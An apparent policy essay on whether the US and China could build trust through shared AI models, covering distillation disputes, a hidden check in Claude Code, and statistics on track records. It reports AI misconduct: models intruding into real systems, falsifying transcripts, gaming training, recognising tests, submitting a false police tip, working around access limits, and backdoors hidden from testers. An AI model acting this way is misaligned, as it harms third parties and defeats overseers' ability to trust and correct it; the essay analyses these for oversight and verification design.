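Sherman grants that Chinese models may contain backdoors, but argues that a ban on them would have deprived an American company of a tool it needed in an emergency. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, concluded that American models should have fewer restrictions. Hugging Face was more careful and said it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It advised vetting a capable local model before an emergency, which seems right and would apply to a model from any country.

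### Copying, a hidden check and a ban

While American companies were adopting Chinese models, the two countries' developers were accusing each other of theft and spying. The main American complaint is about distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says distillation is generally legitimate, but that these laboratories broke its terms and its ban on Chinese access. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace one campaign to the Chinese company MiniMax, and matched the campaign's timing to MiniMax's public product plans.

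In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against operators linked to Qwen, the AI laboratory of the Chinese company Alibaba, involving 28 million exchanges in six weeks. Alibaba had not publicly responded, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In July the Trump administration accused the Chinese start-up Moonshot of using "covert" methods, though not necessarily illegal ones, to build its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable. Beijing calls such claims "groundless". Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic holds the account records that would support or weaken its case.

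The main Chinese complaint concerns Claude Code. In July China's National Vulnerability Database warned that versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 contained a backdoor that could send a user's location and identifying details to remote servers without consent. It advised users to remove or update them, according to The Standard's *China issues backdoor security alert over Anthropics Claude Code*. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that the code was an experiment to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, and that it does not permit the use of Claude in China. Anthropic has since removed the code.

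Both sides therefore agree that Anthropic added a hidden check for signs that a user was in China. "Backdoor" seems too strong a word if it means hidden access or control. eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that no public independent audit has found that the code let anyone control a user's computer or steal programs from it. But a Chinese official asked to share an American tool would have good reason to mention the check, because it was covert and meant to single out Chinese users.

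Alibaba reportedly decided to ban Claude Code from its workplaces from 10 July because of the alleged backdoor. The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) cited a Reuters source on 3 July, and Alibaba had not confirmed the decision. Xiao presents the ban as a response to the government's alert, but news of the ban came before the alert.

These events fit a pattern described in the theory of confidence-building, in which one side's defence looks like an attack to the other. Anthropic believed that Chinese laboratories were copying Claude, so it secretly tried to identify Chinese users. This gave Chinese engineers grounds to suspect the tool, so trust could fall even if neither side was lying.

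### Closed doors in Washington and Beijing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It offered access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic cites national security as its reason for refusing to sell Claude in China.

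The refusal has a plausible security rationale, since a model that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker. But it may mean that Chinese hospitals and banks repair their software later than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander think access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but agree with another analyst that the idea is now "politically radioactive" in Washington.

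On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous requests. Three days later, after reports that users could get around the safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models. The order applied to foreigners in general, not only to the Chinese, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from everyone. The government later lifted the controls on Fable but limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. GLM-5.2 came out while Fable was unavailable. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena compares AI models, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese one.

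American officials have also considered restricting Chinese AI in the United States. They discussed security reviews of Chinese models, including open-weight ones, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Xiao reports that China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies signed an open letter supporting open models. When Sherman wrote in July, the United States still had few restrictions on the use of Chinese models.

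In October China drafted its own export controls on AI technology. Whatever their final form, they cannot remove the copies of Chinese models that Americans have already downloaded.

### What open weights change

Running an open-weight model locally lets users keep their data on their own machines and stay on one version, so it suits the flood project. It also protects them from being cut off. When Anthropic withdrew Fable in June, its customers lost access at once. A company that had downloaded a Chinese model could have kept using it through a much worse quarrel between the two governments.

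Loke and Casper add that researchers anywhere can inspect and test an open-weight model without trusting its developer blindly, which they think makes such models a promising subject for cooperation between rivals. Open weights make testing much easier, but inspecting a model's parameters reveals less than inspecting ordinary software. Outsiders could describe the hidden check in Claude Code because it was written as program code, with recognisable tests for time zones, network addresses and the names of Chinese companies. A large model's parameters are billions of numbers, with no readable instruction such as "if this is a missile site, report a warehouse", even if the model has learned to behave that way.

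Testing can miss such behaviour too. Suppose a developer has trained a model to give a wrong answer whenever a certain pattern appears, and the pattern occurs by chance in one input in a million. Even if the inputs to all 73,000 flood forecasts were independent, the chance that any of them contained the pattern would be only about 7 per cent. If one did, the engineers would probably take the result for an ordinary mistake. A careful developer could also choose a pattern that never occurs in river data.

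Running a model locally therefore does more to protect a user's secrets than to ensure reliable answers. The secrets may still be at risk if the model writes software, because a flaw in its code can end up in a program that connects to the internet.

### From companies to governments

American companies have shown that they can use Chinese models, even for confidential security work, if they run them locally. A government laboratory could do the same now. Private use also gives many engineers practical experience with these models, which would help an American team prepare for a joint trial.

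A company can stop using a model whenever it likes. Lindy can return to Claude if it is unhappy with a DeepSeek model, and most American firms on the model-serving platforms already pay for an alternative. A government that had agreed to check a treaty with a shared model could not quietly switch to another after an unwelcome result. Coinbase can judge a model's results for itself, but a government would also need the other government to accept the shared model's findings.

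Private use also does not build the record that two governments would need, because companies that run the same model separately have little reason to compare its answers. Their experience comes from tasks on which the maker has a strong incentive to perform well, because good service attracts customers.

So far, wider use has not made the two governments trust each other more. Chinese models' share of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter rose sharply in 2026, while Washington discussed sanctions and security reviews. The models' success may even have increased distrust. According to Xiao, the quality of Kimi K3 intensified the American debate about whether Chinese companies had copied their rivals.

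The most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a single model shared in a joint project would probably come from a Chinese company, and the Americans would bear most of the risk of a hidden fault. For translation or river forecasts, the two governments could avoid this imbalance by each running the same two models, one Chinese and one American. The American model might be somewhat weaker, but it would only have to be good enough for the task. Each government would then rely on one model from the other country, and both could examine the cases where the models disagreed.

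## What an AI system's record in minor tasks predicts

Suppose the two governments use a shared AI model for a year to translate 3,000 technical documents, and it makes no serious mistakes. An official then asks whether it could translate messages between the two navies during a confrontation. The record is good evidence of how well the model translates pump manuals and dam specifications. How well it predicts the model's performance on naval messages depends partly on simple statistics and partly on odd behaviors that testers documented in AI models in 2025 and 2026.

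### What 3,000 clean uses can prove

If the model made a serious mistake in one document in 1,000, its chance of getting through 3,000 independent documents without one would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent.

A worse model would be even less likely to get through this many uses without a failure. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on documents like these is below about 0.1 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of uses without a failure.

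Suppose that one document in 10,000 resembles a crisis message in being urgent, ambiguous and dangerous to get wrong. The chance that 3,000 documents include no such document is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. So a model that would fail on every such document could easily have a perfect record.

| Clean uses | Limit on the overall failure rate | Crisis-like cases expected | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
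| 300 | 1% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3 | 5% |
| 73,000 | 0.004% | 7.3 | 0.07% |

Even 73,000 clean uses, the number of forecasts in the flood project, would give officials little evidence of how the model performs in a crisis. If one use in 10,000 resembled a crisis, the record would contain about seven such cases. If the model handled all seven well, officials could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 35 per cent of such cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 crisis-like cases, and therefore about 30 million uses. The real share of crisis-like cases is probably lower than one in 10,000, since the governments would have chosen pump manuals because nothing in them resembles a crisis.

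The 0.1 per cent limit also depends on the 3,000 uses being independent. If the documents were all variations on 30 standard templates, they might amount to only about 30 separate tests, and 30 successes rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent. The limit also applies only to the same model doing the same kind of task. It no longer holds once officials switch from manuals to naval messages. If six successive versions of the model translated 500 documents each, the latest version's own record would support a limit of only about 0.6 per cent.

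Officials also have to notice the failures, and a search can miss some. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

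A model may even tamper with the record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the models had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. The two governments should therefore keep their logs where the shared model cannot edit them.

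### Uneven answers to easy questions

A person who can count the mugs in one photograph can usually count them in another, but AI models are less consistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe a test they built at Google from 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

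Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. The average for these five fell to 85.8 per cent when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on this stricter measure, at 92.4 per cent.

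Part of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent questions all right only about 89 per cent of the time. But the same arithmetic would apply to a treaty tool. If its report drew on 20 satellite images and it read each one correctly 97 per cent of the time, the chance that it read them all correctly would be about 54 per cent.

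Models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than they did on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. For treaty work, the kind of mistake is more worrying than how often mistakes occur. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. A model with a perfect record in translation could still miscount the launchers in a photograph.

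*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of consistency. A model has test-retest reliability if it gives the same answer when a question is repeated, and parallel-forms reliability if its answer stays the same despite changes that should not matter. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eight models' answers to repeated questions about their positions on various issues. On average, a model's answers disagreed with each other 13 per cent of the time and with other models' answers 22 per cent of the time. The first rate ranged from 5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Paraphrasing the questionnaire barely changed the average scores.

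Models may answer questions of fact more consistently than questions of opinion. Still, two governments comparing a Chinese model with an American one could easily mistake variation in a single model's answers for a real difference between the two. They should ask each model every question several times before they give much weight to a disagreement.

### When a model appears to recognise a test

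Some models behave differently when they show signs of recognising a test. In October 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on invented scenarios meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. The model often wrote that it was probably in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the full results to represent its behaviour in real extreme situations and left them out of the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (Anthropic 2025, quoted in Willison 2025).

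A model may recognise a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. When they used it on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they found cases of this, and other methods supported their interpretation.

A model that mistakes real systems for a simulation can do more damage than one that makes the opposite mistake. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its transcripts, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.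 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. It also attributes the incidents partly to the set-up, since in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Joint work on floods and translation has an advantage here over laboratory tests, because it involves real rivers and documents. But governments cannot stage a real treaty violation to see how a model responds. They would have to rely on exercises, and a model might respond differently to those than to a real violation. After years of exercises, it might also mistake a real violation for another exercise.

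### Faults that a maker could plant

A clean record in minor tasks can't show whether an AI system has a fault that its maker trained to appear only in chosen circumstances, just as a state's good conduct can't show whether the state is waiting for higher stakes before it cheats.

Behaviour can also depend on the customer without anyone having planned it. According to SecurityWeek, one model's code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when it was asked to write an application for an American defence contractor. A model can pick up odd associations from its training data, so this is not evidence of sabotage. But the problem would not have shown up in a record built on code for water agencies.

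AI developers' own safety assessments may not cover deliberate sabotage by people. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) argues that the company's models posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. It excludes threats that centrally involve intentional harm by people. That limit is sensible for a company studying its own models, but a rival government would worry most about the excluded threats. After the dispute over the hidden check in Claude Code, Chinese officials would probably notice the gap.

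Investigators can sometimes find such faults. In one test, AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. However, the researchers who set up such a test know that the model has a fault, while a government examining a rival's model would not know whether it had one. If the government found nothing, it could not tell whether the model was sound or the fault was well hidden.

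### New versions

An update can make a model much safer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model reports, gives results from a test of whether models take destructive actions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25 per cent of the time, and the later Mythos Preview failed 0.8 per cent of the time. On a related programming test, in which testers supplied the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who had seen only the first test's results would have badly underestimated how often Mythos Preview could act destructively.

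A model's behavior can worsen quickly during training. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its training tasks and was writing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic was watching for this, but a foreign government that received only the finished model would have to take the company's word that it had caught every such change.

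Improvement on familiar tests may not extend to new ones. Anthropic's researchers reported substantial progress on their original blackmail scenarios, but Anthropic has since published cases of other misconduct, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A government that had monitored an older model by reading its written reasoning would see less of what the new one was doing.

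### The false police tip

Minor tasks can expose a fault as well as conceal one. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page about an unsolved murder had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The instructions forbade the model to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

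The police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, on 28 September. It disclosed the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

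Suppose inspectors verifying a treaty ask a shared model to find a missile's maintenance record, and the host country has lawfully withheld the file. A persistent model might look for another way in, and the host would reasonably regard that as spying. The two governments could learn about this tendency from a trivial task, such as a request for river data behind a login page.

Small faults may also predict large ones. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model then attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. Similarly, in an earlier Anthropic experiment, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on real coding tasks began to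 sabotage safety tools, though no one had taught it to.

These models were extreme by design, and in the newer experiment another AI model simulated the responses to their actions. The results still suggest that officials should take repeated cheating on minor tasks seriously. They give much less reason to feel reassured when a model does not cheat, since it may not have been in a situation that would lead it to cheat.

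### Rehearsals and frozen versions

The most direct way to make up for a lack of crisis-like cases is to create them. If a model handled 300 realistic, independent rehearsals without failing, its failure rate on cases like those would probably be below about 1 per cent. In ordinary use, it would have to process about three million documents to encounter that many crisis-like cases. But the 1 per cent limit applies to real crises only if the rehearsals resemble them, and designers can include only the surprises they think of. Each government would also hesitate to put its most realistic scenarios into a joint exercise, because they could reveal what it fears or how it would respond.

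Anthropic's advice to outside testers would help with some of this. Anthropic recommends stating the limits of an exercise as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. It also recommends checking that every task has a solution, since models are more likely to look for a workaround when a task is impossible. Even if testers do both, a model could still recognise that it is in an exercise.

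Freezing one version of the model solves most of the problem of updates, but the same version may still behave differently on different computers. *The Quine Test* (2026) compares the choices one model version made when two providers ran it. Its usual choice was the same on 92.5 per cent of questions with two possible answers. Many of these questions concerned taste or values, and random variation may explain some of the differences. Even so, the two teams should run the same questions on both copies before they start and whenever either side changes its equipment.

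Both governments should also keep a working copy of every version they have used. Henry reports that when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. After a serious error by a shared tool, each side would want to reproduce the error on its own copy before accepting the other's explanation. The disadvantage of freezing is that known faults, such as a habit of working around restrictions, remain.

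### Separate tests and interpretability tools

Separate testing lets each government look for what worries it most without showing the other its questions. If each side had a 60 per cent chance of catching a given fault, and their methods were independent, at least one of them would catch it 84 per cent of the time. The gain would be smaller if both used the same published tests.

Outside testers do find important problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who stopped after three runs would have had about an even chance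 of seeing nothing wrong. But the test itself caused the harm, and a similar accident during a Chinese test of an American model could start the kind of crisis the project was meant to prevent.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to use. If Chinese testers announced that the shared model had failed but would not say on which questions, American officials might suspect them of inventing the failure to stop a treaty inspection. The two sides could agree that a team must reveal enough of a failed case for the other to reproduce the failure. Each revealed case could no longer serve as a secret test, so both sides would need a large supply.

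Interpretability tools offer another kind of evidence because they let researchers examine a model's internal workings and not only its answers. Each government could use such tools on an open-weight model on its own computers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions of their tool for popular open models. In December 2026 Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to doing work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

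Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). The two governments could therefore reasonably agree to suspend the project if either side's tools found something suspicious, but they should not agree that a clean scan is enough to let the model move on to missile-related tasks.

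## Proposed joint projects and how they are rated

In most of the AI projects that specialists have proposed for the United States and China, the two sides would never use the same system, so they would not build a track record with a shared tool. What each government could learn from a project depends on how closely the two would work together.

| What the two sides would do | Examples | What they could learn about |
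|---|---|---|
| Talk | Hotlines, incident reports, crisis exercises | The other government |
| Work in parallel | Test reports on their own models, labels for AI-made images, published safety research | The other side's methods and candour |
| Use one system together | Joint attacks on one model, perhaps disaster forecasting or software repair | The tool, and how the other government behaves around it |

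### Hotlines, test reports and exercises

Participants in the 2023 workshop on confidence-building for AI drew up the broadest list, which Shoker and colleagues record as seven measures. Crisis hotlines, incident sharing and table-top exercises, in which officials act out an imagined emergency, are forms of talk. Developers in each country could separately publish system cards, which describe a system's uses, limits and test results, and mark AI-made content so that others can trace it. They could also share datasets and evaluations. Only collaborative red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, would clearly be joint use, and only if both sides tested the same model.

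The participants saw weaknesses in most of these. Outsiders often cannot check a system card because they lack access to the model, and a rival may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Shoker and colleagues therefore want red teaming to support the cards. People can remove some watermarks by paraphrasing a text or compressing an image. Even a simulation can be hard to organise where trust is low.

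Later proposals also call mostly for talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) suggests a dialogue on military AI, a leaders' summit and unofficial meetings with more technical experts. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and want its Cooperative Monitoring Center to help with the unofficial meetings.

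The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists five outcomes that Washington should have sought in September: an emergency line, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, a declaration in favour of publishing research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. Publishing research is parallel work rather than joint use. The think tank argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use American methods to make their own models safer. It also wants the working group to explore a Chinese idea of "joint testing and possible regulation" of dangerous capabilities, which could become joint use, though the stakes would hardly be low.

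### Disasters, software flaws and open models

Sun Chenghao's proposals are the closest to the flood project. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun suggests pilot projects in climate monitoring, disaster management, public health warnings, smart agriculture, forecasting infectious disease across borders and digital basic education. Sun would place them within United Nations frameworks and expects only a modest improvement in relations.

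Sun does not specify whether the two countries would use one system. They could work in parallel, each forecasting influenza with its own model and posting the results on a UN website. Running the same model on pooled hospital reports would instead begin a record about a shared tool. Disease forecasting is both a more revealing test of a government and a riskier project than rainfall forecasting, because a government may want to hide an outbreak to protect its trade or reputation. A civilian subject also offers little protection from politics, as China's suspension of climate cooperation in 2022 showed.

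Another proposal is to use new models to fix flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Banks and hospitals in both countries depend on much of the same code. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already does this without Chinese members. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the project's partners had found more than ten thousand flaws by late May 2026, although Anthropic had not released the raw data. Aspen Digital thinks finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty. Volunteers and companies now struggle to check the reports, write fixes and install them.

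A joint project would therefore help more by repairing software than by finding more flaws. But an unrepaired flaw is also a way into the other country's computers, and a government that learned of one might keep it secret and use it for spying. The two sides could avoid this by starting with flaws that already have a public repair. Each team would give the old code to its copy of a model, and the teams would then compare which flaws the copies found and whether their repairs worked. The teams would need to use flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, because otherwise it might only be recalling the answers.

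A joint project could focus on open-weight models. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper propose a working group of technical and policy experts that would meet regularly and might later agree on standards for high-risk models. Both countries have results to compare, since American testers have examined DeepSeek's models and a think tank linked to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 leading open coding models. MacCarthy and Schonander would instead limit official talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and leave out open-source policy, export controls and access to American models. But two laboratories could run the same reliability test on the same downloaded model without discussing whether governments should restrict such models, so a small joint trial could fit both proposals.

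### Which research rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety research. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They assess four areas of research for these risks, roughly as follows.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Leaked secrets | Opportunity for harm |
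|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Unlikely for most methods | Avoidable if both already know the claim | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden way to fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable | Little, beyond bending standards to suit one side |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, since it has many uses | Less likely, since all partners have access | Details of national systems | Backdoors and misuse of computing power |
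| Evaluation methods | Mostly indirect | Techniques that draw out a model's full ability | Serious for cyberattack tests | Access to models and test systems |

Verification and protocols are rated highest because both can involve sharing little that the two sides don't already know. For example, if a developer declares how much computing power it used to train a model, a method for confirming that figure need not reveal how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare such verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mainly record existing knowledge.

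This ranking measures risk but not benefit, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. Two governments could safely agree on a form for incident reports without learning anything about whether a model can read satellite images. Verification research could contribute more to a future treaty tool, especially if the two sides build it in the open and pay outsiders to find faults, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a defence against backdoors.

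Other specialists favour research of this type. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends cooperation on some verification methods, risk standards and evaluations, and compares it to Boeing and Airbus sharing safety information. It cites Bucknall and colleagues, so the two recommendations are not independent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a sequence that runs from early verification research to prototypes, then shared research facilities, and finally a formal agreement. Much of the verification research remains to be done. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points to technical problems that countries must solve before they can show each other that their AI systems have particular properties.

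*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and that inviting Chinese experts into existing forums would be an important first step. American and Chinese scientists already do some safety research together. Bucknall and colleagues found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author.

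### Where the two countries' documents agree

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies and company papers, to find topics that both countries might accept. They collected the documents in April 2024, extracted 430 passages and graded the agreement on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

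Agreement was strong on the dangers of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about the systems they are dealing with, on using AI to improve safety, and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and several other topics. Agreement on "pilots and testbeds" was weak, which means that the documents differed in understanding or emphasis, not that either country opposes pilots. Officials planning a joint pilot should probably begin by asking each other what it is for.

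A project can get a good grade even when the two countries' priorities differ. Both want developers to test their models, but American documents stressed weapons and cyberattacks, while Chinese testing paid more attention to forbidden content. One Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography.

The American half of the comparison is also out of date, because it relies heavily on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues add that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. They recommend that technical talks on standards cover the reliability and robustness of commercial products and leave national security to the official dialogue. A joint test of flood forecasts or translation would fit within that limit.

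### Kimmel's poll of thirteen specialists

In 2026 Kimmel asked thirteen people which topics an official AI safety dialogue should take up. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six took part in unofficial dialogues or worked on AI safety. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that a government dialogue would make meaningful progress, and on value, the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

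Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave cooperation a better than 50 per cent chance on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the highest-rated topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that AI could worsen; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

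None of these leading topics is low-stakes. A flood project would probably have scored high on feasibility but low on value. Kimmel would instead choose a grave subject and start small, with exchanges of information that require little of either country. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 took a similar approach.

Thirteen respondents are too few to support strong conclusions. Kimmel found the former officials through professional connections and the others through connections and referrals, so neither group is a random sample. Even if Kimmel had chosen the officials at random and all seven had agreed on something, as few as 65 per cent of all such officials might share their view. One respondent can also change a topic's average score. If the seven scores add up to 20, the average is 2.9, but it would be 3.1 if one respondent had answered two points higher.

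The difference between the groups is more believable than the ranking of any one topic because it appeared across almost the whole list. But the twelve ratings are not independent, since an optimistic person will tend to score everything higher. A simple explanation for the difference is that the former officials had watched many dialogues with China fail, while people who doubt that talking helps rarely join unofficial dialogues. All seven former officials were American, so the poll provides little evidence about what Beijing would accept.

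### What surveys of the public can add

Public hostility could stop a project that specialists like, but the available surveys are an uncertain guide to public opinion. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* gathered 1,028 valid responses about the risks of AI from students at Peking University and Tsinghua, in nearly equal numbers, so it is better evidence about a future elite than about the Chinese public. The students answered through online platforms exclusive to their universities, and those who chose to respond may care more about AI than their classmates do. The margin of error for a random sample of that size, about three percentage points, therefore does not apply.

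Its designers modelled it on work by Western pollsters such as YouGov and Monmouth University, which makes the questions easier to compare. But a comparison with American adults would not separate the effect of nationality from those of age and education. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a January 2019 report on public opinion, found that only a minority of Americans thought American or Chinese AI research was the "best in the world", although the two countries already led by almost any measure of total output. That survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it came years before most people had used a chatbot.

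Pollsters would learn more by asking adults in both countries the same question about a specific task than by asking about trust in AI or support for cooperation in general. Someone may want the two governments to cooperate and still object to a flood warning from a Chinese model. A poll could ask, for example, whether people would accept forecasts from a system that American and Chinese engineers test together.

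### An illustrative flood pilot

The design below is only an illustration of what a joint project would have to settle, and its numbers are examples.

Both teams run the same two general-purpose open-weight models, one Chinese and one American. A specialised river model might forecast better, but its record would be of little use to anyone who later wanted a tool for reading inspection reports. If a US federal agency were to run the Chinese model, it could not come from DeepSeek. In the days before a November 2026 technology conference in Wuzhen, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026).

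A university in each country runs the models, and the national river services supply readings and continue to issue their own warnings. Asia Society points out that neither government has an institution that combines model testing, security authority and diplomacy. Universities can do the testing, but each government would have to name an official who can release data and answer complaints.

Before the water arrives, each team saves the readings, the model version and settings, its forecast, a range that should contain the river's peak nine times out of ten, and the national service's forecast. The teams then exchange a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. Once the water has arrived, they add the true level.

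**What counts as failure?** The teams agree on this before they begin.

| Event | Likely source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 95% of promised readings arrive in a month | The government that promised them | A written explanation within two weeks |
| With full data, 83 or fewer of 100 storms peak inside the range | The model | Suspend it and test it again |
| Two copies give different forecasts from the same data | Equipment, settings or an altered copy | Run both again before the next storm |
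| A model tries to contact an outside server, or a saved file no longer matches its fingerprint | The maker, the model or a team | Stop the project and investigate |

The teams choose one gauge for each storm in advance so that no storm is counted more than once. If the ranges are accurate, about 90 of 100 peaks should fall inside them, and 83 or fewer would do so by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. A model could pass this test by giving uselessly wide ranges, so its central forecasts must also be at least as accurate on average as the national service's.

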